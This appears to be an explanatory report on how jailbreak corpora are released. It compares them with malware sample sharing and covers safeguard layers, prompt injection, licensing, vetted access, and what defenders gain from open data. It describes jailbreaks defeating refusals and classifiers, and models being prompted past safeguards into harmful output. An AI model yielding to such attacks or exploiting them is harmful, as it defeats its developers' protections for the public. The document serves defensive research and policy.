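# Norms for publishing jailbreak corpora, and what malware sample sharing teaches about them

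## What is a jailbreak corpus?

A jailbreak corpus is a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make AI models do what their safeguards exist to prevent. Many corpora also include the models' responses, labels that record which prompts worked, and sometimes the code that generated the prompts. Developers and academic researchers use them to compare models, test existing defences and train new ones. The same files can help someone who wants a model's assistance with a cyberattack or a weapon, so anyone who assembles a corpus has to decide how much of it to release.

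Antivirus researchers have faced much the same decision since about 1990. They need malware samples to build scanners. These samples are copies of working malicious programs, kept for study or for testing defences, and any that are good enough to test a scanner can also infect a computer.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

A company that offers a powerful model to the public usually protects it with several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse.

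Refusal training takes place before release, after a model has learned to predict text. The developer trains the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, until it declines requests in forbidden areas. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, not a fixed rule, and the strength of that tendency varies a good deal. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

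A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens prompts or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the classifiers Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Testers exploited this separation, because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. The newer classifier processes the prompt and answer together, screening the answer in batches while the model is still producing it. This takes more computing power, so a later version first screens every exchange with a lightweight classifier and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a more accurate model for a decision.

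Which requests a classifier should block is a matter of policy as well as accuracy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately has its cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys legitimate users, but it also means a jailbreak can get past the classifier without producing anything dangerous.

Account monitoring works over a longer period. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how a company can log what users do, ban those whose intentions appear malicious, and check identities. OpenAI also makes its model more cautious for accounts it rates as higher risk. A user whose prompt gets past both the model and the classifier may therefore still lose the account. A prompt that a corpus lists as "working" worked against one particular combination of these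 layers, often the trained refusals alone.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. A person who runs one on their own machine doesn't face the outer layers, which are anyone else's classifiers and monitoring. NIST notes that further training can remove the refusals too, so that person may not need a jailbreak at all. Open-weight models are still relevant to jailbreaks because attackers can develop prompts on them in private and then try those prompts on closed models, sometimes successfully.

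### Prompt injection, and how far a jailbreak reaches

Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, to turn the system against its user or operator. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. Willison (2024) explains in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that the weakness lies in applications that join a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing instructions to forward the owner's sales figures to a stranger. The user is the victim in that case but the attacker in a jailbreak. The two can overlap, because some safety rules are in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and injected text can override those as well. NIST, however, calls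 the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for some attacks by the user.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. Willison's 2024 judgment that the most common harm from jailbreaking was an embarrassing screenshot now looks dated.

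How much harm a jailbreak can do depends partly on its reach. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only as far as the safety margin, and narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. For testing, Cunningham and colleagues use a more precise definition, counting a jailbreak as universal if it consistently defeats the safeguards on a majority of the test questions in a single domain. By that standard, a jailbreak can be universal for weapons questions and fail in every other domain. Universality is different from transferability, NIST's term for success on models other than the one on which the attacker developed the prompt.

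Copying a universal jailbreak from a public file saves the time it takes to find one. In Anthropic's bounty programme, testers found four jailbreaks against the older classifiers that drew answers to all eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The testers reported that these took 27 hours each on average. They found one against the newer design, after 100 hours.

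Uplift is what an attacker can do with the published material that they could not do without it. It can be close to zero even when a jailbreak works. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had prompted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and the model was unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and classed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but comparing a jailbroken model with less capable ones is the right way to measure uplift.

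Uplift also changes with time. Anthropic's *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would give an attacker no uplift.

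### The layers of a corpus

"Releasing the corpus" can mean releasing some or all of its parts: the harmful requests, the general tactics, the full working prompts, the models' responses, the code that generates new attacks, and the labels recording what worked on which model and when.

Existing datasets show that a jailbreak corpus has separable parts. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, turns 720 base requests, 100 of them benign, into 6,406 jailbreak prompts. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled JailbreakDB, a large corpus with a column that separates raw harmful requests from those rewritten or wrapped with an evasion tactic. A second dataset holds the responses, labels and test settings, with identifiers that link each result to its prompt. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, keeps prompts, responses and verdicts together,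 along with each attack's settings, success rate and number of queries. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes datasets written by hand from those gathered through search engines and those generated by language models. If a program generated the prompts, researchers also have to decide whether to release that program.

An invented record makes the layers easier to compare. Suppose a bakery has trained its cooking assistant, Crumb, never to reveal the recipe for the founder's ginger biscuits.

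| Layer | Content of the invented record |
|---|---|
| Harmful request | "Give me the recipe for the founder's ginger biscuits" |
| Tactic | Hiding the purpose of the request inside a story |
| Full working prompt | A 300-word text, ready to paste |
| Response | The recipe, with quantities and oven temperature |
| Generating code | A program that writes new prompts for any forbidden recipe |
| Labels | Crumb 2, 3 March: worked in 9 of 10 tries. Crumb 3, 20 April: 0 of 10 |

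None of the rows is worrying when the request is about biscuits, but if it were about a nerve agent, some rows would be more dangerous than others. The request would add almost no danger, since anyone who wants the recipe can ask for it unaided. A long technical question may be an exception, if its wording reveals which step matters. The tactic is a phrase like those in any survey of the field. A new tactic deserves more care, but the reader still has to turn it into a prompt that works.

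The full prompt removes that labour. Anyone can paste it, and if the jailbreak is universal, they can reuse it by naming a different forbidden recipe. But the prompt becomes less dangerous once the bakery trains Crumb, or a classifier, to resist it.

The response does not fade in the same way, because it is the recipe itself, and fixing Crumb later does not take it back from people who have read it. The harm depends on how good the recipe is, and a jailbroken model can give poor advice. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Defenders often don't need the text of the response, only the fact that Crumb revealed the recipe.

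Code that generates jailbreak prompts also remains useful after a fix, because its owner can run it again to produce new prompts once the developer has blocked the old ones. It is probably the most useful layer for an attacker who plans to keep attacking, and for a defender who wants fresh test material for each new model.

Labels contain no attacks, but they can reduce a large collection of mostly ineffective prompts to a short list of those that work. Researchers also need them to measure whether defences are improving. However, labels are less reliable than they look. Hong and colleagues ran an automated judge twice over the same saved responses to one attack. When the judge received the full jailbreak prompt with each response, it marked between 83% and 94% of the responses as harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the attack. When it received only the plain request with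 each response, it marked between 3% and 18% as harmful.

### The malware equivalents

Antivirus researchers have terms for the different forms in which people can share malware or knowledge of it. Most of these terms have a rough counterpart in a jailbreak corpus.

| Malware form | What it is | Nearest jailbreak counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A prose account of what the program does | An account of a tactic |
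| Hash | A short string computed from a file, which matches exact copies without revealing the contents | The hash of a full prompt |
| Signature | A pattern by which a scanner recognises a known malicious file | A pattern by which a filter recognises a known prompt |
| Disarmed sample | A malicious file altered so that it cannot run but researchers can still study it | A prompt with its essential passages cut out |
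| Live sample | A working copy | A full working prompt |
| Source code | The text from which a programmer can build the program, or a variant of it | The code that generates new attacks |

Hashes, signatures and disarmed samples are the interesting rows in the table because they let two researchers confirm they have the same threat, or let a customer block it, without sharing a working copy. They carry over to prompts imperfectly. Changing one word of a prompt changes its hash but may not change its effect. A disarmed program will not run, but a reader may be able to guess what is missing from a disarmed prompt. The model's response has no close counterpart in the table. Whether a jailbreak is more like a malware sample or the software flaw that malware exploits is a separate dispute.

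### Ways to release

A researcher with a finished corpus has four basic options. Open release lets anyone download the material. Vetted access, which dataset sites often call gated access, limits it to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A private report goes only to the developers of the affected models. Withholding means that the researcher keeps the material, though they may still announce that it exists. The researcher can choose a different option for each layer of the corpus, for example by publishing the tactics and labels, offering the prompts to vetted colleagues, sending the generating code to developers and deleting the responses.

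In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports a flaw privately, then publishes it once the developer has fixed it or an agreed period, called the embargo, has passed. The practice comes from software security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has received reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors and then published advisories. Embargoes under those norms lasted a few months, during which finders could privately warn other affected parties.

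How a jailbreak is shared affects how dangerous it is. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes an axis for discoverability, on which a public technique gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak openly raises its score immediately, and nobody can undo it. Secrecy has drawbacks too. *JailbreakBench* acknowledges that researchers have hesitated to release such material, but makes its own public partly because developers can use it to train models to resist the attacks. A large company can do some of this with a private collection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, for example, describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A university group or a small developer has no such collection unless somebody shares one. This leaves the questions of who should receive each layer of a new corpus, and when,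 and how much AI researchers can learn from malware researchers, who have shared samples for decades.

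## How are jailbreak corpora released today?

Anyone can download most published jailbreak corpora without filling in a form or proving who they are. A few recent releases are more restrictive, but they are small, and the largest collections are among the easiest to get.

### Merged collections

Researchers built the largest corpora by combining earlier ones. JailbreakDB contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, each stored as a system prompt and a user message, along with 1,094,122 harmless prompts for comparison. Hong and colleagues released it on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. They also released their dataset of responses and labels there, with 166,200 records for harmful requests, and made the platform on which they ran 20 attacks open source.

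PICorpus is almost exactly the same size, at 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but it covers prompt injection. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) built it from twenty public datasets and left out collections devoted purely to jailbreaks. The two fields are not completely separate, because some techniques appear in both.

These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous a corpus is. Part of PICorpus comes from public hacking competitions, and Damianakis and Psounis included every distinct entry from those, successful or not. In two of the contests, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML capture-the-flag, only about 2% of distinct entries achieved their objective. But PICorpus keeps the success labels wherever the organisers released them, so a reader can discard the failures in a few seconds.

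The organisers of those contests could publish winning entries with little worry, because contestants were attacking systems set up for the purpose. Companies that pay for jailbreaks of their real products usually require the finders to keep them confidential, so few of those prompts reach a public corpus through these programmes.

### Thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts

Smaller corpora follow the same pattern. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen prompt sets that researchers released between 2023 and 2025 to test whether models refuse to write malicious code. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. All thirteen were fully open at first release, and none had a takedown policy, meaning a stated way to request a prompt's removal.

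Part of this result follows from how Young and Moody chose the sets. They looked mainly for public releases, so a group that kept its prompts private had little chance of appearing. The result is still informative about vetted access, because a corpus available on request could have met their criteria if its paper described it well enough, and they found none.

The thirteen sets would not all be equally useful to an attacker. Several, including AdvBench and RMCBench, consist of undisguised harmful requests. Publishing these is easy to defend, since anyone can type a request for ransomware. MalwareBench applies eleven jailbreak techniques to each of 320 handwritten requests, producing 3,520 prompts. Several of the thirteen, released just as openly as the undisguised requests, contain working malware or attack templates with reported success rates above 60%, according to Young and Moody.

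The authors of the sets did choose different licences:

| Licence | Corpora | Permission to republish |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | AdvBench, CyberSecEval (code), JailbreakBench, CIRCLE, ASTRA | Yes, if the licence notice stays attached |
| CC BY 4.0 | RedCode, CySecBench | Yes, with credit |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | MOCHA | Yes, with credit, for non-commercial purposes |
| None stated | RMCBench, MCGTest, MalwareBench, Scam2Prompt, JAWS-Bench | Unclear |

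"None stated" means that Young and Moody found no licence on the paper's web page or in the dataset's description. There may be one in the files. If there isn't, copyright normally stays with the authors, so anyone can download the corpus but nobody can safely republish it.

A person who wanted a prompt removed would often struggle to find someone to ask. For six of the sets, the only contact Young and Moody recorded was the issue tracker on GitHub, where the files are hosted. They recorded no contact for the other seven. One of those seven is under an account whose name begins "anonymous-author", presumably left over from anonymous peer review. An issue tracker is also an awkward place to report a dangerous prompt, because it is normally public and the complaint would show other readers which prompt to look for.

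### What happens when someone merges a corpus

Licences matter here mostly because they affect how widely the prompts are redistributed. Damianakis and Psounis accepted only datasets under the MIT licence, so that they could legally redistribute the result. They also required each dataset to be openly downloadable, to label its attacks in some form and to contain prompt injections. None of their conditions concerned how much harm a prompt could do. A researcher who chooses the MIT licence out of habit permits this sort of copying.

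The MIT licence lets anyone copy, merge, republish or sell the material, and it has no clause for withdrawing that permission. CC BY 4.0 explicitly makes the permission irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. The original authors can release their next version under a different licence, but that doesn't affect copies people already have.

Suppose a university group publishes 300 jailbreak prompts under the MIT licence in March. In April the compilers of a larger corpus copy them in, convert them to a common format and remove duplicates. In June a company releases a new model, and the group discovers that twelve of its prompts defeat the model's safeguards on most weapons questions. The group deletes its dataset the same day. The larger corpus still contains the twelve prompts, and the licence allows its compilers to keep them there. The compilers may well agree to remove them if the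 group asks, but people who downloaded either file in April or May will still have the prompts, and neither the group nor the compilers know who those people are.

A partial clean-up is easier when a corpus records where each entry came from. PICorpus does this, so its compilers could easily remove one source's contribution from the next version. Without that information, someone has to search for the prompts by their wording, which later editing may have changed. But good research practice can make removal incomplete. Scientists want old versions of a dataset to stay available so that they can repeat each other's experiments, and those versions still contain whatever the new one has dropped.

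Criminals will copy a file whether or not it is licensed, but a permissive licence also leads to legitimate copies on well-known sites, with working download links. An author who wants to be able to withdraw a prompt later has to restrict access before the first release.

### Two restricted releases

Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, plan a more cautious release of their own corpus. They started with 17,175 prompts from four public datasets and reduced them to 1,554 requests for working malicious code, with another 388 requests for harmful information as a comparison set. They plan to release the code publicly and put the prompts on Hugging Face behind an access form, for "bona fide researchers" who work on testing refusals, interpretability or other defensive subjects.

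Before granting any access, Young and Moody planned to notify the maintainers of the four source datasets and give them fourteen days to respond. They also promised to remove prompt text within thirty days if a source author asked, because two of the datasets had no explicit licence and were included on a fair-use argument.

The terms of the other two weren't simple to establish either. Young and Moody give CySecBench's licence as MIT in this paper but as CC BY 4.0 in their review.

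Both time limits serve the people who made the earlier datasets. Young and Moody call the fourteen-day notice "responsible-disclosure coordination", but unlike coordinated disclosure, it does not warn the developers of the affected models. A developer that found one of its model's weaknesses in the prompt bank could ask for a delay or a removal, but would have no right to either under this procedure.

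The access form may also offer little protection. Every prompt comes from a public dataset, and the selection code and labels are due to be published too, so a competent programmer could probably rebuild most of the collection without applying. The material is not especially dangerous by the field's standards. At least 922 of the 1,554 prompts have no jailbreak around them. These are the prompts from RMCBench and AdvBench, which Young and Moody's review classes as direct requests, and MalwareBench's 320 original requests, which they took without the jailbreak versions for reasons of experimental design. By comparison, JailbreakDB, which is on the same website, contains several hundred thousand jailbreaks.

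The form has some value because it records who received the files, which the university group in the example above badly needed, and makes casual bulk copying less likely. In their review, Young and Moody describe access controls as one of the few obstacles to mass copying by hostile users, and recommend them mainly for prompts that draw out complete, runnable malware. They aren't neutral, since they offer their own prompt bank as the model to follow. Their recommendation still seems sound, and it would make more difference for a corpus of new jailbreaks than for a selection of old requests.

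Mozilla's AI security project, 0DIN, publishes a weekly file of weaknesses that researchers have reported, but withholds most of the prompts (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). Most records contain only the type of weakness, the model affected, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. The few that 0DIN has approved for full release also contain the prompt, the model's response, versions of the prompt adapted to particular industries such as medicine or finance, and signatures for detecting the attack.

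0DIN therefore vets the records but not the people who download them. A prompt stays out of the public file until it is approved. It then becomes available to everyone at once under a CC BY 4.0 licence, and can't practically be recalled. The approach suits material that becomes less dangerous over time, since reviewers can wait for a fix before they approve a record. However, Thal doesn't give the criteria for approval, so an outsider can't tell whether reviewers do wait. The approved set is meant to grow as more records pass review.

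The adapted versions were presumably included so that, for example, a company running a medical chatbot could test it with medical prompts. They also save an attacker the work of adapting the original. A more cautious release could have published the general prompt and the detection signature, and shared the adapted versions only with organisations that asked.

The public file is only part of what 0DIN holds. When a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made headlines in June 2026, 0DIN announced that it already had eleven in its catalogue. The company sells security services and benefits from appearing to have many jailbreaks, so the number deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, public corpora give a poor picture of how many working jailbreaks exist at any time. They contain what somebody chose to publish, often after the period when it was most valuable.

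### Publishing without an institution

Many jailbreaks come from hobbyists, who can post them without a university's approval or a conference's acceptance. The best-known hobbyist is an anonymous prompt-writer called Pliny the Liberator. *elder-plinius* (Downes, 2025) links to Pliny's public GitHub repository of prompts that get past the safeguards of Anthropic, Grok and other services. Defenders can copy these prompts into their tests, and anyone else can misuse them just as easily.

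Some people in this scene publish jailbreaks openly on principle. Downes notes that an interview with Pliny raised the question of whether safeguards censor both the AI and its users. Someone who believes they do will see little reason to keep a jailbreak quiet until the developer has fixed the safeguard, because they object to the fix itself.

Even so, Pliny doesn't publish everything. In July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it. Such an announcement warns the public that a safeguard can fail, but doesn't give anyone the means to defeat it. However, a developer can't fix the flaw without seeing the jailbreak, and outsiders can't check from the announcement alone whether the jailbreak works, how many kinds of harmful request it covers, or whether a weaker model would have given the same help.

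Other independent finders have taken a middle course. They describe a jailbreak in general terms, withhold the prompt and send the details privately to the affected companies, which can then work on a fix. The description still carries some risk, particularly if the jailbreak combines techniques that are already public, because a skilled reader may only need to know which ones to combine.

### What conferences require

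Academic researchers have to get past reviewers, and conferences ask them about ethics. The paper checklist at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors have to respond, but they can answer "no" if they justify it, so the checklist doesn't oblige them to restrict access.

At least five of the thirteen papers in Young and Moody's review of malicious-code corpora appeared at refereed venues: RedCode and JailbreakBench at NeurIPS, RMCBench at the software-engineering conference ASE, MalwareBench at the language-technology conference ACL, and MOCHA in the *Findings* of its sister conference EMNLP. Young and Moody found the same open access and lack of a takedown policy in these five as in the unrefereed papers. Reviewers may have asked for changes that don't show up in the published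 versions, but vetted access wasn't among them.

Ethics statements tend to concentrate on whether the researchers created anything new. Young and Moody's statement for their prompt bank says that they produced no new malware, that every prompt had already appeared in a published dataset, and that they asked models only to classify the prompts, not to answer them. This is a fair defence against the charge of inventing weapons, but it doesn't address the effect of collecting and sorting the prompts. Somebody who wants requests for runnable malware would rather have 1,554 that five models have checked than 17,175 of mixed quality. To their credit, Young and Moody don't rely only on the prompts already being public, since they added the access form as a precaution against misuse.

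Their review proposes modest requirements that a conference could adopt without settling the harder question of who should get access. Authors would state a licence from the first preprint, name a maintainer, and give an email address for removal requests, separate from the one for general correspondence. A reviewer could check all of these in a minute. A removal address is most useful in the first days after release, before other people have merged the corpus into their own.

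## How much does an open corpus help defenders?

Defenders use attack data to train models and classifiers, compare defences, check each other's results and warn customers. An open corpus can help with all of these, but with some much more than others. A few dozen prompts may be enough to train a classifier against a new tactic, while a well-known test set can become almost useless once developers have trained on it.

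### How a classifier learns from examples

To train a classifier, a developer starts with a language model and a set of prompts labelled "block" or "allow". For each prompt, the model outputs a probability that it is harmful. A training program compares this with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of examples. The developer then chooses a threshold, the probability above which the classifier will block a prompt. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifiers blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

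Suppose someone uses a story about a lighthouse keeper to get the ginger-biscuit recipe out of Crumb, the bakery's assistant. If the bakery trains its classifier on that one prompt, the classifier may just learn to block lighthouse keepers. So the bakery uses a language model to write a thousand more prompts that apply the same trick with other characters and other secret recipes. The trick is then the main thing the blocked prompts have in common, so the classifier learns to detect it. The bakery also adds harmless stories about baking, labelled "allow", because otherwise the classifier might block every story. If an attacker later tries the trick with a new character, the classifier will probably block that prompt too.

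Defenders can sometimes use a description of a tactic instead of examples. Anthropic did this for the 2025 classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. It gave a model without refusal training written rules about what to block and had it generate matching requests and answers, which Anthropic then varied by translation, paraphrase and other means. It also gave the model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks. In automated tests on chemical weapons, a model protected by the resulting classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Anthropic withheld some details for security reasons, so full prompts may have played a larger part than its published account suggests.

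### Blocking a family of attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much protection a single example can give. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they gave the defence one successful prompt. A language model summarised the strategy, then made 1,000 attempts to write similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers used the results and harmless conversations to retrain a classifier that screened prompts for GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models.

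They then attacked with two kinds of new prompt. Familiar variants applied the same strategy to requests the classifier had not seen. Unfamiliar variants changed the strategy, for instance by hiding the request in a different code. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6% for familiar variants and 93.6% for unfamiliar ones, and the classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. When the researchers trained on repeated copies of the original examples instead of generated prompts, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full 1,000 attempts per strategy.

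Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to filter out the attacks, similar to antivirus signatures. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of familiar variants more than fifteenfold. The patterns lost much more of their effect on unfamiliar variants than the retrained classifier did.

These are strong results, but the researchers had chosen the attacks in advance, and nobody was trying to evade the retrained classifier. The approach also depends on someone noticing a jailbreak soon after its first use. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that even this may be too late if a single answer can do serious harm.

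*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security firm Sangfor uses a similar method to update the small classifier it sells to clients. When staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. Language models work out how the technique disguises requests, then apply the same disguise to plain requests from Sangfor's own pool to produce about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, some of which were new kinds of harmful content rather than new jailbreaks. It failed on an attack in a language that the models wrote badly.

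Training the classifier on one family of attacks helped it mostly with that family. Ming and colleagues score it on a scale where 100 means it misses no attacks and blocks nothing harmless. Its score on prompts disguised as mathematics rose from 58 to 69 while Sangfor trained it on five other threats, then to 97 once Sangfor trained it on that disguise. In the same round, its score on a similar attack, which the team rebuilt from an academic paper, rose from 77 to 92, so it hadn't just memorised Sangfor's examples.

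A corpus for training classifiers needs variety more than size. Thirty examples of a new tactic would probably improve a classifier more than ten thousand near copies of an old one. If JailbreakDB covers few tactics, it may be much less useful for training than its size suggests.

A jailbreak keeps much of its value as training material after developers have fixed it, which is an argument for publishing late. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. They took harmful requests from 31 public sources and had Claude reword each one and write a harmless counterpart. For instance, a question about printing banknotes was paired with one about printing stage money. They put these pairs inside 257 jailbreak templates from two public collections first released in 2023, and inside four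 simple encodings, which gave them about two million examples. The probe had to judge whether the request inside the template or encoding was harmful, so it didn't matter whether the jailbreak still worked on any current model.

### Published prompts as a test

Wu and Wei built their own data because the public sets were poor for measuring progress. On some, a probe was close to perfect after only 32 labelled examples, so the scores could not distinguish a good probe from a better one. Others had too few examples, and the probe was still improving after training on all of them. On many, a program that only counted words could predict the labels.

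A test set also loses value when its prompts get into training data, a problem called contamination. A classifier then scores well on prompts it has already seen, so its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models, safeguard classifiers that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on 145 new prompts written for the study. All ten models did worse on the new prompts.

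These figures exaggerate the problem for some models. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts appear to be harmless ones from ordinary conversations, while almost all the new prompts are harmful, so a guard model that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the published set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in the whole test, so it was about equally bad at catching published and new ones. Qwen3Guard's fall is mostly real, because it caught 82% of all the harmful prompts, which works out to roughly 90% of the published ones.

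Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but doesn't claim to have proved it. The new prompts may instead have been harder. Many were framed as business or research requests, and some, such as a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, would look innocent to a human reader as well. A better test of contamination would check whether the score still fell on new prompts written in the style of the old ones.

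Researchers can easily cause contamination by accident. The published attacks in Young's test came from JailbreakBench and two collections of real-world jailbreaks, and a year later Wu and Wei drew on all three for their own data. They tested their probes on separate examples, so this doesn't undermine their results. But anyone who trained a guard model on their data and then ran Young's test would get an inflated score. A search of that data for exact copies of the JailbreakBench requests would find few, because Claude had reworded them.

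JailbreakBench is no longer a clean test for developers once they train on its prompts. Its prompts also become outdated, much like the WildList, the antivirus testers' list of viruses in circulation. The compilers of a new corpus could avoid the first problem by publishing one part for training and withholding another for testing.

### Attackers who adapt

Even an uncontaminated test set has a more basic weakness: its prompts are fixed, while a real attacker who fails can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Their automated attacks propose prompts, score how close each one comes to succeeding, and repeatedly write variations on the best ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. Most of the 12 defences had attack success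 rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defences were trained on collections of attacks, so their results are relevant to how much a corpus helps. Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark but 96% of adaptive attacks. StruQ, another prompt-injection defence, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model itself to resist jailbreaks, failed in every case the researchers tried. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise to an attacker who can search for new ones.

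Their attackers had large amounts of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores when attacking them. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not what resources that would take. They still think filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Someone who copies prompts from a public corpus fits that description, so a fixed test is a sensible minimum. A defence that fails it will not stop people who copy and paste, but passing is weak evidence that it will stop anyone more determined.

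Rapid response partly addresses this problem, because the defender keeps adapting too. But it still needs fresh examples, which a corpus published two years ago can't supply. Sangfor gets many of its examples by watching its clients' traffic.

### Comparing defences and repeating experiments

Researchers can't fairly compare two defences tested on different prompts. Hong and colleagues attacked 11 models with and without nine defences, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout, and found several ways to misread a success rate. Some models looked safe because they couldn't carry out the disguised request, not because they refused it. Some defences turned a safe answer into a harmful one. A table of average success rates would have hidden both effects, but the researchers could see them because they had kept the answers to each request with and without the attack and the defence.

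Shared data also lets other people check results. Peng and colleagues published their attacks, defences and scripts, so anyone can rerun the experiment. Young reasonably withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the new prompts were a fair test, which is the main doubt about the study. Vetted access would largely solve this, since a few independent researchers are enough to check an experiment.

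### Who depends on public data

The largest developers would lose the least if public corpora disappeared, because they see attacks in their own traffic and can pay people to find more. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in an early bounty programme with 405 participants. Cunningham and colleagues report that human testers later spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its production classifiers. Anthropic also has internal collections of attacks for setting thresholds. Large developers also use public data. Wei works at Anthropic, and the probes in Wei's study with Wu depended on public data.

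Sangfor uses both private and public sources. It has client traffic and its own testers, but it also collects techniques from recent preprints and security forums, and it supplemented its original training data with samples from public benchmarks.

Academics often have no user traffic to draw prompts from. Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, took 1,300 of the study's 1,445 prompts from public datasets. Without them, Young could not have compared old prompts with new ones.

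A small firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may have even less. The original developer's classifiers and monitoring don't protect it, and it has few users whose attacks it could learn from. Data-sharing agreements between the large developers, such as the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those companies to use more, don't necessarily include it. The firm can download a guard model, but Young's results suggest it shouldn't trust the published scores.

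The firm could also copy Sangfor's method. Training takes about six hours on eight high-end processors, which a small company can rent, and existing language models generate most of the data. The firm would still need a general training set (Sangfor started with about 200,000 records) and then about thirty examples of each new technique. It could get much of the general set from public datasets. The examples would be harder to get, because finders have the most reason to keep the newest techniques private.

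Small firms also tend to run small models, which need more data. When Wu and Wei tested probes on judging whether statements were true, a probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 labelled examples to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, compared with about 240 on a model 144 times larger.

### Which uses need full prompts?

Defenders can do a good deal of this work without a large public file of working jailbreaks.

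| Use | Material that would be enough | Full jailbreak prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier against a tactic | A description, some examples and related harmless prompts | Between one and a few dozen |
| Setting a threshold | Ordinary harmless conversations | None |
| Comparing defences on a fixed test | The same prompts, settings and judge for every defence | Many, preferably ones that developers haven't trained on |
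| Repeating an experiment | The original prompts, responses and labels | All of them, but only for the people checking |
| Testing against adaptive attackers | Plain harmful requests, a copy of the defence and a way to generate attacks | None to begin with |
| Warning customers | The tactic, the affected versions and the success rates | Usually none |

The best reasons to share full prompts are to let researchers compare defences and repeat experiments. Researchers can do both without the prompts being public, and comparisons become less reliable once they are. Training defences also requires some full prompts, but a well-chosen sample of each tactic would provide most of the benefit.

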